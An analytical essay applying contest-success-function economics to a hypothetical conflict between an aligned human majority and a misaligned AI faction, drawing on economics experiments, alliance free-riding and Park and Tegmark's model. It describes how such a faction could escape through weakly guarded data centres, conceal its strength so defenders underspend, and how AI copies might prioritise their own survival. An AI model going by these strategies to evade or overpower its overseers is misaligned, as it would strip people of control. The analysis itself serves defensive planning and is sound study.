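Insurgency depends on rare strokes of luck. *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions* (Che and Gale, 2000) studies a difference form in which luck is uniformly distributed, so it can't overcome a gap between F1 and F2 above a certain size. Side 1's chance of winning is 0.5 + s × (F1 − F2), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

If s is 0.01, the threshold for fighting is 100, as it is in the logistic form with k at 0.04. With values of 400 and 150, the stronger side would need a force of 100 to make the weaker side indifferent, and the weaker side would attack with 150. But a lead of 50 guarantees victory, so the stronger side would cut its force slightly. It would still be certain to win if the weaker side did nothing, and it would lose to an attack of 150 with or without the cut. This therefore can't be an equilibrium.

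Ewerhart shows that insurgency occurs in Che and Gale's version only if the weaker side's value is exactly 1/s. As that value rises past 1/s, submission turns directly into war. In the logistic form, by contrast, even a small cut in the steady force slightly increases the risk of defeat, which is enough to deter the cut. Whether a conflict can settle into occasional attacks therefore depends on the probability of extreme luck, which is especially hard to estimate because extreme luck is rare.

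### The difference form in the common-pool model

In the common-pool model, the faction can't keep its own resources by staying out of the fight. One more unit of effort raises its share by k × p1 × p2, but it gives up a fraction p1 of the unit it could have produced. The faction therefore gains from fighting harder as long as k × p2 × I is above 1, where I is total output, and the majority gains as long as k × p1 × I is above 1.

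One-sided submission can't be an equilibrium here. If the majority fights and the faction doesn't, p2 is larger than p1, so the faction must gain even more from fighting than the majority does. Peace is still possible if k is low enough. Hirshleifer (1988), in *The analytics of continuing conflict*, had already found such an equilibrium in a model where both sides also produce. With 100 units in total, peace requires k to be at most 0.02. But this peace would be bad for the majority, because the difference form gives each side half the pool when neither fights, leaving the majority with 50 units instead of 95.

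With k at 0.1, the faction puts all 5 of its units into fighting, and the majority's best effort satisfies

0.1 × (95 − F2) = 1 + exp(0.1 × (F2 − 5))

The solution is about 23.2 units. Total output is then 71.8, and the faction takes 13.9 per cent of it. In the next table, both sides grow while k stays at 0.1 and the faction's share of resources stays at 5 per cent.

| Total resources | Faction's resources | Majority's effort | Faction's success, difference form | Faction's income, difference form | Faction's success, ratio form (m = 1) |
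|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 23.2 | 13.9% | 10 | 22.4% |
| 200 | 10 | 36.6 | 6.5% | 10 | 22.4% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 94.4 | 1.2% | 10 | 22.4% |

Under the difference form, the faction's income is 10 units in every row. The majority stops adding effort when k × p1 × I equals 1, and p1 × I is the faction's income, so that income must be 1/k. This is twice what a faction with 5 units would have earned if each side had kept its own output, but a fifth of what a faction with 50 units would have earned.

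Under the difference form, the paradox of power therefore depends on absolute size. The faction's share of income exceeds its 5 per cent share of resources only while total resources are below about 255 units. Beyond that, even the weak form of the paradox fails. The ratio form has no such limit, and under it a faction with 50 units would earn 174.

### Does k stay fixed as both sides grow?

At k = 0.1, a lead of about 7 units doubles a side's odds of winning. If k stays fixed, the same lead still doubles them when both sides are ten times as large. This requires the total effect of luck to stay the same as the sides grow, which might happen if one accident at a single critical site decided the outcome.

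If luck came from flaws shared by every machine on a side, a tenfold increase in resources would lower k to 0.01, and the faction would again take 13.9 per cent. If it came from many small, independent accidents, the same increase would lower k only to about 0.032, and the faction would take 4.0 per cent, less than its share of resources.

The value of k also depends on how resources are counted. If every chip became ten times faster, computing power would grow tenfold with no extra machines. If luck came from hardware failures, each failure would remove ten times as much computing power, so k should fall to a tenth of its old value. If luck came from a power cut of fixed length that stopped only one side, the computing power lost would also grow tenfold. Buying ten times as many separately powered machines could leave k much higher than making the chips faster would.

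Several economists have tried to modify the difference form so that size has less effect, but Ewerhart shows that this can conflict with a property Hirshleifer wanted. Hirshleifer wanted each extra unit of effort to raise a side's chance of winning by more than the last until the forces were exactly equal. No smooth function that treats the sides alike can have this property if the chances depend only on the ratio of the efforts. Alcalde and Dahm's function can combine this property with dependence on the ratio alone, but only because it isn't smooth in Ewerhart's strict sense. When the forces become equal, the gain from each extra unit switches abruptly from rising to falling instead of levelling off first.

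So an estimate of k from small clashes can be badly wrong for a large conflict. In the example with 1,000 units, the faction ends with a smaller share than it started with unless k falls to about 0.025, a quarter of its value in the smaller conflict.

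## Do people and AI agents fight as the models predict?

In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the resources, the prize and the contest success function, calculate the equilibrium, and see how far the players depart from it. This avoids most of the measurement problems that make data from wars hard to use. The players are usually students who earn real money that depends on their choices, but the stakes are far smaller than in a war.

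### Tests of the paradox of power

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested Hirshleifer's model in 24 experiments with 279 people choosing between production and conflict. Some players had the same partner in every round, while others had a random partner each time. The experiments compared equilibrium play with a cooperative outcome, in which the players earn more as a group.

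The results overwhelmingly favoured the equilibrium, but this comparison alone doesn't establish the paradox of power. Suppose two players with 40 and 60 units each spend half their units. Their total effort is 50, the same as in the equilibrium when m is 1, and far from the cooperative outcome. But the poorer player wins only 40 per cent, which is its share of resources, so its relative position doesn't improve. To show the paradox, experimenters must also find that poorer players commit a larger fraction of their resources. Baik and colleagues count the 1998 experiments as support for the paradox itself.

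The players also drifted somewhat towards cooperation. This drift was stronger among those who kept the same partner, and stronger in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Departures from equilibrium tended to be positively correlated. Durham and colleagues conclude that these patterns are consistent with players learning to cooperate.

Random mistakes could produce some of the same drift. At m = 4, players with 40 and 60 units would both spend 40 in equilibrium. The poorer player has nothing more to spend, so any mistake it makes reduces its effort and looks like restraint. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the drift was stronger between regular partners, so learning to cooperate better explains that part of the result.

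Restraint of this kind needn't weaken the paradox. In the running example, the faction spends 5 units and the majority 17.4. If both halved their efforts, the ratio would stay the same and the faction's success would still be 22.4 per cent. The faction's income would rise from 17.4 to 19.9 units and the majority's from 60.3 to 69.0, because both would produce more.

### Poorer players and less able players

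People also seem to react to disadvantage for reasons that Hirshleifer's model leaves out, and the kind of disadvantage matters.

*Inequality and Competitive Effort* (Fallucchi and Ramalingam, 2018) compared the effects of unequal resources, ability and possible outcomes in two-player contests for a prize. Players with lower ability reacted very aggressively to their stronger opponents, but players with fewer resources did not. Total effort was also higher when abilities differed than under the other two kinds of inequality.

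The basic model does not explain this aggression, because in it both sides put in the most effort when they are evenly matched. If two sides value a prize at 100 and m is 1, each puts in 25 units of effort when their units are equally effective, but only 16 when one side's units are four times as effective as the other's.

The stronger players were cautious too. Those with greater ability mostly spent enough to secure a high chance of winning, whereas those with other advantages adapted their effort to what their opponents did. To interpret these choices, Fallucchi and Ramalingam used quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The results suggested that money mattered less to players when the contest itself was biased.

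These results weaken the idea that being poor makes people fight desperately. They don't refute the paradox of power, because wealth shouldn't affect effort in a fixed-prize contest if both players have enough resources to spend the equilibrium amount. The results also suggest a risk for the majority in the running example. If the faction has fewer units but uses each one much more effectively, the human members of the majority are the less able players and may fight harder than their own interests justify.

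In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017), players divided their resources between production and protection, then bargained over what they had produced. If they failed to agree, they fought and the winner took everything. Across different endowments and contest success functions, most players invested too much in preparing for a fight, but many then compromised even when fighting would have been more profitable.

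Risk aversion could explain the compromises, but it explains the heavy preparation less easily, unless players saw protection as insurance. A majority that arms heavily and then compromises loses some production but avoids the one-in-five chance of losing everything.

### How much people overspend

The most common finding in contest experiments is that people spend more than the equilibrium amount. An experiment by Baik and colleagues, in which all players in a session had equal budgets, shows how large the excess can be and how much it depends on the design.

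Groups of three students competed 25 times for a prize of 180 tokens, with m at 1. In equilibrium, each would bid 40 tokens. The budget per round was 90, 180 or 540 tokens, depending on the session. In a fourth version, players had 180 tokens per round and also received a single payment of 360 tokens that they couldn't bid. One member of each group won the prize, so winnings averaged 60 tokens per player. The last column of the table subtracts the average bid from this.

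| Budget per round | Average bid | Excess over equilibrium | Average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46.4 | 16% | 13.6 |
| 180 | 69.5 | 74% | −9.5 |
| 540 | 45.9 | 15% | 14.1 |
| 180, plus a single payment of 360 | 46.6 | 17% | 13.4 |

With a budget of 180 tokens, the three players together spent about 209 per round on a prize worth 180. If a player's two rivals each bid 69.5, the player's best bid is about 19, which would gain 2.6 tokens on average. Bidding nothing would also be better than bidding 69.5.

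Bids fell over the 25 rounds but stayed above 40. The excess at the largest budget wasn't statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't show that people overspend under all conditions. But Baik and colleagues cite Chowdhury and Moffatt's analysis of 39 contest experiments, in which the excess also first rose and then fell as budgets grew relative to the prize. The timing of payments mattered too in an experiment by Price and Sheremeta, where players bid more when they received the budget for 20 rounds at the start than when they received a smaller budget in each round.

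Players in Hirshleifer's game gradually became more cooperative, while players in these contests overspent. One likely reason is that players in Hirshleifer's game could also use their resources for production, so holding back from fighting created something for the two of them to share. Cooperation may also be easier between two players than among three.

### Mistakes, the pleasure of winning, and spite

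Players in these contests lose little by bidding too much or too little, and they lose less by bidding too much. If a player's two rivals each bid 40, bidding 60 instead of 40 lowers the player's earnings by 2.9 tokens on average, and bidding 20 lowers them by 4. Baik and colleagues paid players 3 pence per token of their average earnings over five rounds, so a player who bid 60 throughout would have earned about 9 pence less in total than one who bid 40.

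A limited budget also affects whether mistakes raise or lower bids. Players who chose completely at random would bid half their budget on average, which is 45 tokens from a budget of 90, 90 from 180 and 270 from 540. All three averages are above 40, so randomness pulls bids upward. Mistakes can therefore explain why bids rose when the budget went from 90 to 180, but not why they fell at 540.

Another proposed cause is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth an extra 133 tokens to each player, the equilibrium bid rises from 40 to 69.5. But at the smallest budget, where few bids reached the limit, an extra 29 tokens is enough to explain the average bid of 46.4. The pleasure of winning would have to vary with the budget to fit all the results.

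Spite has a similar effect. A player who values each token that rivals lose as much as gaining 0.74 of a token would also bid 69.5 in equilibrium. An experimenter can't tell this player from one who enjoys winning by effort alone, but could do so by replacing the rivals with a computer program that earns nothing. Spite should then disappear, while the pleasure of winning might remain.

Baik and colleagues attribute the fall in bids at the largest budget to a wealth effect, meaning that richer players care less about winning. The fourth version of the experiment supports this, because the single payment lowered bids to about the level seen with the largest budget without changing how much players could bid. However, the explanation relies on risk aversion, and a separate measure of each player's attitude to risk didn't predict bids.

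Miguel and colleagues found that lack of rain increased civil conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. A fall in income may make fighting more attractive. But this is weak evidence for the paradox of power, because drought can make both sides poorer. In the common-pool model, halving both sides' resources doesn't change the fraction that each commits to fighting.

### When only one side can overspend

In the running example, the faction already commits all 5 of its units, so only the majority can overspend. If the majority exceeded its equilibrium effort by 74 per cent, as the players with the middle budget did, it would spend 30.2 units instead of 17.4. The faction's success would fall from 22 to 14 per cent and its income from 17.4 to 9.2 units, while the majority's income would fall from 60.3 to 55.6 units. Human overspending would therefore weaken the paradox of power for a small faction.

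A majority that doesn't know the best amount to spend should prefer spending too much to spending too little. Overspending by 10 units would reduce its income by 3.1 units, whereas underspending by 10 would reduce it by 8.1.

### Which of these habits could AI agents share?

No published experiment appears to have tested the paradox of power with language-model agents. Experiments with people offer some guidance, but each cause of overspending in people depends on something that may differ in an AI system.

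Arithmetic mistakes should matter less for an agent that can calculate its optimal effort. But this calculation only helps if the agent knows the contest success function, and in a real conflict it would have to estimate m or k from poor data. A language model trained on human writing might also copy human habits in a game it recognises, even if it could work out a better choice.

Training could produce something similar to the pleasure of winning. If developers reward an agent for completing a task and don't penalize it for using computing power, the agent has almost no reason to limit its effort. It would then use everything available to it, even for a prize worth very little. This could happen with the majority's AI systems as well as the faction, and the majority would lose more because it has more resources to use up.

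An agent that learned from games with one winner and one loser might treat a rival's loss as its own gain. With m at 1, two agents that valued a rival's loss as much as an equal gain for themselves would each spend 50 units on a prize of 100. That is twice the usual equilibrium amount, and their combined spending would equal the full value of the prize. But the wealth effect would disappear in an agent that values every unit equally, so a large budget wouldn't reduce its spending as it seems to have reduced the students' spending.

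A useful test would give the same model both roles, so that the two sides differ in resources but not in skill. With m at 1, agents with 40 and 60 units should then spend equal amounts. The test would also vary the numbers and the description of the game, because the model's training data may include accounts of the original experiments. If an agent spent very different amounts when the instructions described a war instead of a lottery, its choices would reflect the wording more than the incentives.

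*Decisiveness, peace, and inequality in games of conflict*, by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, provides a suitable way to vary decisiveness. Its players have unequal access to productive resources and meet repeatedly. In one game, each player's chance of winning depends on relative spending, and in the other, whoever spends more wins. In a common-pool version with m set to 1 in the first game, a faction with 5 units should win 22 per cent of the time in that game and almost never in the second.

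Such tests should also measure arming and attacking separately, as Baier, Seelos and Rittmannsberger (2024) do in *Peace in an unequal world?*, an experiment on choices between weapons and production. An agent that arms heavily but never attacks poses a different problem from one that attacks whenever it can, and a single measure of fighting effort can't distinguish them.

*Peace in an unequal world*, a registered design for an experiment at the Technical University of Munich, adds the option of giving resources to the other player in one of its two conditions. In the running example, the common-pool model with m at 1 predicts that if the majority gave the faction 12.4 units of output that the faction couldn't use for fighting, the faction would have as much as it expects from war, and the majority would keep 82.6 units instead of its expected 60.3.

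The same transfer would fail if the faction could turn it into fighting effort, because with 17.4 units of resources the faction could expect 24.3 from war. The majority would have to give it 20 units, bringing it to 25, before it could expect no more from war than from peace. The majority would still keep 75 units, but only if the faction honoured the peace once it had five times its original resources.

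## Does a majority made of many separate parties fight as one?

The aligned majority's 95 units would in practice belong to many companies, governments and individuals. If each decides separately how much to fight, it uses up its own resources in fighting, while all of them share in a victory. Each therefore has a reason to leave the fighting to the others, which economists call free-riding.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that free-riding makes large groups weak. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, quote an earlier version of the argument from Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives the thousand francs to one person. That person would work hard for the measure and the thousand would barely resist it, although the total at stake is the same for both sides.

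*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applies this reasoning to NATO. In its example, Big Atlantis values defence more than Little Atlantis does. Once they are allied, Big Atlantis alone buys more defence than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none. The split is less extreme if spending on defence makes a country feel poorer, but the larger ally still pays more than its share.

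NATO's figures for 1964 fit this fairly well. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across the fourteen members that Olson and Zeckhauser list, the rank correlation between a country's economic size and the percentage it spent is 0.49. It rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which spent 7.7 per cent while fighting to keep its African colonies. But American forces also served purposes outside the alliance, so free-riding doesn't explain the whole gap.

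Olson and Zeckhauser expected free-riding to shrink or disappear in an all-out war. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it increasing protection. The parties in a majority may therefore free-ride most while the threat still looks distant.

### Only as strong as the keenest member

Suppose that the majority's members add their efforts together, that each unit of effort costs one unit of resources, and that m is 1. If the majority's total effort is X and the faction's is Y, one more unit from any member raises the majority's chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)². A member with a stake of V therefore wants the total to rise until

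V × Y / (X + Y)² = 1

The member's own effort doesn't appear in this condition. If the others have already supplied the total that it wants, it adds nothing.

Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg solved this contest for two groups whose members all have the same stake. Each group's members together spend a quarter of one member's stake, and each group wins half the time, whatever its size. Leininger (2002) explains in *Contests over Public Goods* that when a group gains a member, the others cut their effort by exactly as much as the new member contributes.

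Suppose the majority has nineteen members, each with a stake of 5, and the faction also has a stake of 5. Each side spends 1.25 units of effort and wins half the time. If the nineteen acted as one party with a stake of 95, they would spend 4.5 units, the faction would spend 0.24, and the majority would win 95 per cent of the time. Free-riding reduces the majority's effort by 3.3 units and its chance of winning by 45 percentage points.

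Baik later allowed the members' stakes to differ and found that only the member with the largest stake fights. If one member had a stake of 23 and the other eighteen had 4 each, the total would still be 95, but the majority would win 82 per cent of the time. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". It is unfair to the member with the largest stake, but the majority is safer than it would be if stakes were equal.

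Free-riding weakens the majority even more in the common-pool model. Suppose each of the nineteen members has 5 units of resources, and if the faction's success is 20 per cent, every member loses 20 per cent of its own output. Together the nineteen put only 3.0 units into fighting, compared with 17.4 for a united majority, and the faction's success rises from 22 to 62 per cent. If the members instead pooled their remaining output and divided it equally, they would fight as hard as a united majority, because all nineteen would share the loss of any member's output.

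Leininger also considers members who try to beat the average player's payoff instead of maximising their own, as they might if successful behaviour spreads by imitation. In the solution he studies, the larger group does worse, and nineteen members would beat a faction of two only about 10 per cent of the time. A member who contributes nothing can upset even this outcome. However, his model assigns players to groups at random, which suits a population of similar agents better than two sides with fixed and opposed goals.

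### When each extra unit of effort costs more

If small groups were stronger, dividing an enemy would make it more dangerous. Esteban and Ray point out that this contradicts the maxim "divide and conquer", and they trace the difference to how the burden of effort grows. When each further unit of effort is harder for a member to supply than the last, a group can supply the same total more easily through many small contributions than through one large one.

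Suppose a member's cost is half the square of its effort, so that the cost of one more unit equals the effort it already makes. Each of the nineteen contributes X/19, and the conditions for the majority and the faction are

5 × Y / (X + Y)² = X/19
5 × X / (X + Y)² = Y

Dividing the first by the second gives (X/Y)² = 19. The majority therefore exerts 4.4 times as much effort as the faction and wins 81 per cent of the time. Free-riding still keeps it below the 95 per cent it would reach if united.

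The result also depends on whether the members divide what they win. In the middle column of the table, victory is worth 5 to each member, as it might be if it made them all safe. In the last column, the nineteen members equally divide a prize worth 5 in total, such as captured hardware.

| Cost rises with | Majority's success, benefit shared by all | Majority's success, prize divided |
|---|---|---|
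| Effort | 50% | 5% |
| Effort to the power 1.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Effort squared | 81% | 50% |
| Effort cubed | 88% | 73% |

Esteban and Ray find that if costs rise at least as steeply as the square of effort, larger groups do better no matter how much of the prize their members have to divide. (In this example, size makes no difference if costs rise exactly with the square and the members divide the whole prize.) If costs rise less steeply, a larger group does better when enough of the prize benefits every member without being divided. When costs rise with effort to the power 1.5, the nineteen win more than half the time if at least 19 per cent of the prize is undivided.

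Whether costs rise like this depends on what members contribute. Esteban and Ray expect time to become harder to give up, because there are only 24 hours in a day, whereas a firm that can borrow freely pays the same interest on every dollar. A company that lends idle computers to the common defence gives up little at first and much more once it has to interrupt paying work. If it can instead rent any amount of computing power at a fixed price, its costs barely rise and the free-riding problem returns in full.

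### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

The majority's strength need not be the sum of its members' efforts. In his 1983 work on public goods, Hirshleifer also considered cases in which only the best or only the worst effort counts.

The parties' efforts at shared monitoring roughly add up, because every hour someone spends reading logs raises the chance of noticing an attack. If one laboratory can build a detection tool that protects everybody, only the best tool matters. If the faction can escape through any poorly guarded data centre, the majority's defence is only as good as its weakest site.

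When only the best effort in each group counts, at most one member of each group makes any effort. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) shows that this need not be the member with the most at stake. Suppose one member of the majority has a stake of 14 and expects another, with a stake of 5, to provide the defence. To improve the defence, the first member would have to replace the second's effort entirely instead of adding to it, which isn't worthwhile. The majority therefore wins half the time, although it would have won 74 per cent of the time if the member with the larger stake had provided the defence.

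When only the weakest effort counts, free-riding disappears, because any member that cuts its effort lowers the whole group's. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, finds that the members with the lowest stakes are decisive. There are several equilibria, since no member gains from exerting more effort than the least active one. The next table assumes that the members settle on the best equilibrium.

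| What counts | Nineteen stakes of 5, divided | Nineteen stakes of 5, united | One stake cut to 1, divided | One stake cut to 1, united |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | 50% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Best effort | 50% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Weakest effort | 50% | 50% | 17% | 49% |

When nineteen members each guard a site, a common command helps a great deal if one member cares less about security than the rest, because it would direct resources to that member's site. The other eighteen might even do well to spend their own resources on securing it. If all nineteen are identical, a common command doesn't help, because raising security at every site takes nineteen times the resources of raising it at one.

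### Making members pay their way

Olson and Zeckhauser note that states solve the problem with taxes, and labour unions solve it with compulsory membership. A levy that split the cost of every unit of effort equally would be enough for the nineteen members who add their efforts together at a constant cost. Each member would then pay a nineteenth of the cost and still receive its own full benefit, so it would want the same total effort as a united majority.

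Punishment could also deter free-riding. In the united majority, each member contributes 0.24 units of effort. A member that contributed nothing would be better off by nearly that much, because the majority's chance of winning would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A fine of 0.23 units would deter it if the others always noticed, and a fine of 0.9 would be enough if they noticed one time in four. But somebody has to check contributions and impose the fine, and members can free-ride on that work too.

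If victory brings a prize that the members can divide, they could share it in proportion to effort. Suppose again that the prize is worth 5 in total and that costs are constant. The nineteen have a 5 per cent chance of winning if they share the prize equally and a 95 per cent chance under the proportional rule. But the proportional rule also makes them compete with one another for larger shares, and together they spend 4.5 units. Their total expected gain, after subtracting effort, is 0.24 units under either rule. The proportional rule is therefore worth adopting only if the majority cares about stopping the faction as well as about the prize.

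### Rivalry inside the faction

A faction of several AI systems could have the same problems as the majority. *Group Contest with Internal Conflict and Power Inequality* (Choi, Chowdhury and Kim, 2011) models groups of two whose members fight a rival group and, at the same time, fight each other over the winnings.

Suppose two AI systems make up the faction and face the divided majority, which fights like a single party with a stake of 5. If the two systems are equally strong, each expects half the winnings. The faction then fights as if its stake were 2.5 and wins 33 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. The internal fight also uses up half of what the faction wins. If one system fights four times as effectively as the other, the stronger one expects 80 per cent of the winnings and makes all the effort against the majority. The faction then wins 44 per cent of the time, and the internal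 fight uses up 32 per cent of the winnings.

This advantage of unequal power depends on the two systems' efforts simply adding together. If the faction needed work from both, a system that expected only a fifth of the winnings would do little, and an evenly matched pair could fight harder than an unequal one.

Copies of one system might avoid free-riding altogether if they all wanted the same change in the world and didn't care which copy made the sacrifices to achieve it. If each copy put its own continued operation first, they would have the same free-riding problem as the nineteen members of the majority.

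### How groups behave in the laboratory

Earlier experiments on group contests, including one by Abbink and colleagues in 2010, used identical members whose efforts were added together. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, varied how members' efforts combined. Each group had one strong member, who valued the prize at 60, and two weak members, who each valued it at 30.

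When the members' efforts were added together, theory predicted that the strong member would spend 15 and the weak members nothing, but both kinds of member spent significantly more. When only the best effort counted, the strong members made most of the effort, as predicted. When only the lowest effort counted, there was almost no free-riding, and all three members spent similar amounts, in line with the equilibrium that is best for the group.

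In another version, one group's members valued the prize at 90, 15 and 15, while the other's valued it at 60, 30 and 30. With each group's efforts added together, the first group should have won 60 per cent of the time because it had the member who valued the prize most, but the second group was more likely to win.

Sheremeta found that neither risk aversion nor a dislike of inequality could explain the extra effort. Social identity, the tendency to treat a group's success as one's own, explained part of it. People in the majority might therefore do better than the 50 per cent that the theory predicts for nineteen equal members. But these groups had only three members, and a company that answers to its shareholders may be less loyal to an alliance than students are to a team.

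### Disunity among those whom AI threatens

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between people who want to restrict AI that replaces human workers and those who promote such AI. The promoters are a movement of people and companies, but the same mathematics can describe a faction of AI systems.

Each side has one or more parts, and one part from each side fights at a time. In the basic version, a side's odds of winning a battle equal the ratio of its part's strength to the opposing part's. A win moves the front one step forward and a loss moves it one step back, until one side has no ground left. Splitting into more parts makes each part weaker but gives the side more steps to fall back before it loses.

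Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a strong enough opponent. The table applies their formula to a faction that fights as a single part.

| Faction's share of all resources | United majority wins | Majority in two parts wins | Majority in nineteen parts wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% | 86% | 21% |
| 40% | 60% | 57% | 8% |

Against this faction, the majority does best by fighting as one only when the faction holds more than a third of all resources. A majority with 95 units does slightly better split into two parts than united, because it can then lose a battle and recover. This advantage depends on the assumption that a defeated part can fight again at full strength.

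In the second half of the model, members decide whether to unite, which requires everyone's consent and means that each must give something up. Suppose victory is worth 5 units to each of nineteen separate members and the faction really holds 40 per cent of all resources. Uniting raises the majority's chance of winning from 8 to 60 per cent, so each member should be willing to give up as much as 2.6 units. A member who thinks the faction holds only 5 per cent would give up nothing, because it expects a 95 per cent chance of winning either way. One who thinks the faction holds 99 per cent would give up only 0.05 units, because it expects to lose either way.

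Park and Tegmark call these two attitudes complacency and defeatism. Members also refuse to unite if they care little about the future, underestimate how much defeat would harm them, or expect to gain from the other side's victory.

The model requires unanimous consent to merge, which removes one of the main temptations in Olson's argument. A member can't stay out, let the others unite, and then share their victory. In a real alliance a member often can, so free-riding may be a bigger obstacle than the model implies. But a real alliance can also go ahead without a member that hopes the other side will win, whereas in the model that member can block the merger.

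Park and Tegmark describe their historical evidence as preliminary. In Napoleon's first Italian campaign, 38,000 troops separated and defeated 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. In North Africa during the Second World War, 36,000 British troops routed 150,000 Italians whose defensive positions were too far apart to support one another, though the British were also far more mobile. These cases show that a divided army can lose to a much smaller one, but they don't show how often a divided majority loses, because they were chosen as examples of division failing.

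## What changes when a side's strength is hidden?

In the contests so far, each side knows how strong the other is. A majority may not know how strong a misaligned faction is. Economists model this by assuming that one side knows its own strength, while its rival can only assign a probability to each strength it might have. They call the possible versions of the hidden side its types.

In a fixed-prize contest where m is 1, valuing the prize more affects a side's chance of winning in the same way as having effort that takes fewer resources or is more effective. A hidden valuation of the prize can therefore represent any hidden strength.

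### A faction that could be weak or strong

Suppose the majority values the prize at 1. The faction values it at 1 (the strong type) or 0.25 (the weak type) with equal probability, and only the faction knows which. Each unit of effort reduces a side's payoff by 1.

Whatever its type, the faction chooses its best response to the majority's effort M. If it values the prize at V, it spends √(V × M) − M and wins with probability 1 − √(M/V). The majority has to choose one level of effort for both types. An extra unit raises its chance of winning by 1/√M − 1 against the strong type and by 2/√M − 4 against the weak type. The average of these gains must equal the unit's cost:

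½ × (1/√M − 1) + ½ × (2/√M − 4) = 1

This gives √M = 3/7, so the majority spends about 0.184.

| Faction's type | Majority's effort | Faction's effort | Faction's chance of winning | Faction's expected gain | Majority's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, known | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Strong, hidden | 0.184 | 0.245 | 57% | 0.327 | 0.245 |
| Weak, known | 0.160 | 0.040 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.640 |
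| Weak, hidden | 0.184 | 0.031 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.673 |

The strong type benefits because the majority thinks it may be weak, and the weak type suffers for the opposite reason. A faction with 5 units would have enough units for either role. If the prize were worth 20 units to the majority, the strong type would spend 4.9 units and the majority 3.7.

Hurley and Shogren (1998), in *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information*, found that the uninformed side spends less when it is more uncertain about its rival, which lowers its average odds of winning. In the example, the majority would spend 0.237 if it knew that the faction valued the prize at 0.625, the average of the two values.

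Sometimes only one side knows what the prize is worth, though it is worth the same to both. A faction might know whether a data centre holds anything useful when the majority does not. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) gives conditions under which the uninformed side is more likely to win. If the prize is worth 1 or 0.25 to both sides with equal chance, the uninformed side spends 0.141 each time and wins 56 per cent of contests. It wins 75 per cent of contests over the poor prize, on which the informed side spends little, but only 37.5 per cent of those over the valuable one. Total spending averages 0.28, compared with 0.31 if both sides or neither knew the value, which agrees with Wärneryd's general result for m = 1. *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2013) shows that the uninformed side's lead disappears when the larger effort always wins.

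Malueg and Yates (2004) and Fey (2008) studied contests of this kind in which both sides have private information. If the majority's value were also hidden, and equally likely to be 1 or 0.25 independently of the faction's, a strong side would spend 0.205 and a weak one 0.051. This is exactly what each would spend on average if both values were known. The strong faction in the first example therefore gains from secrecy only because the majority's value is known.

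### When it pays to look weak

Both types would like the majority to think they are weak. If the majority were sure it faced the weak type, it would spend only 0.16, and the strong type would win 60 per cent of the time and the weak type 20 per cent. If the majority were sure it faced the strong type, it would spend 0.25, the strong type would win half the time, and the weak type would give up.

Hidden resources have a similar effect in the common-pool model. Suppose the faction has 10 units and the majority has 90, with m at 1. The majority would spend 21.6 units if it knew this, but only 16.8 if it believed the faction had 5. The mistake would raise the faction's success from 32 to 37 per cent.

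A strong enough faction does better to reveal its strength, because the majority fights hardest against an equal and reduces its effort against a clearly stronger rival. The majority's effort would be 0.22 against a faction that valued the prize at 2, 0.16 at 4 and 0.09 at 9. In this example, the strong type would gain from revealing itself only if it valued the prize at more than 4. In general, a faction does better to look weak if the majority's value is above the square root of the product of the two types' values, and to look strong if it is below.

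*Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak 2018) derives this condition for a newcomer who can spend resources to display ability before competing with an established rival. Its example is a mystery swimmer racing school athletes. If he is a former Olympic champion well past his prime, he should conceal his name, because the others would train harder if they knew it. If he is a champion at his peak, he should reveal it, because the others would see little point in trying.

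In this model, a weak newcomer can't prove that it is weak, because displays take less effort for an able newcomer, which can copy anything the weak one does. When both types want to look weak, neither makes any display and the rival learns nothing. When both want to look strong, the able newcomer can make a display that the weak one can't match. Denter and colleagues find that such displays benefit both sides, since the rival stops wasting effort on a contest it will probably lose.

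A faction with 5 units could intimidate the majority by being more skilled, but hardly by being more determined, because wanting the prize more wouldn't give it more units to use. If each of its units were nine times as effective as the majority's and both sides valued the prize at 20 units, it would need to use only 1.8 units to win 90 per cent of the time.

### Wars that both sides would pay to avoid

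A side that hopes to settle without fighting has a reason to look strong, because a stronger side can insist on better terms. War destroys some of what the sides are fighting over, so there should be a division that both prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that they may still fail to agree on one, partly because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this argument to AI.

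Suppose a faction and a majority are bargaining over 100 units and a war would destroy 20 of them. The faction knows whether its chance of winning a war is 20 or 50 per cent, while the majority thinks the two are equally likely. War is worth an average of 16 units to the faction if its chance is 20 per cent and 40 units if its chance is 50 per cent.

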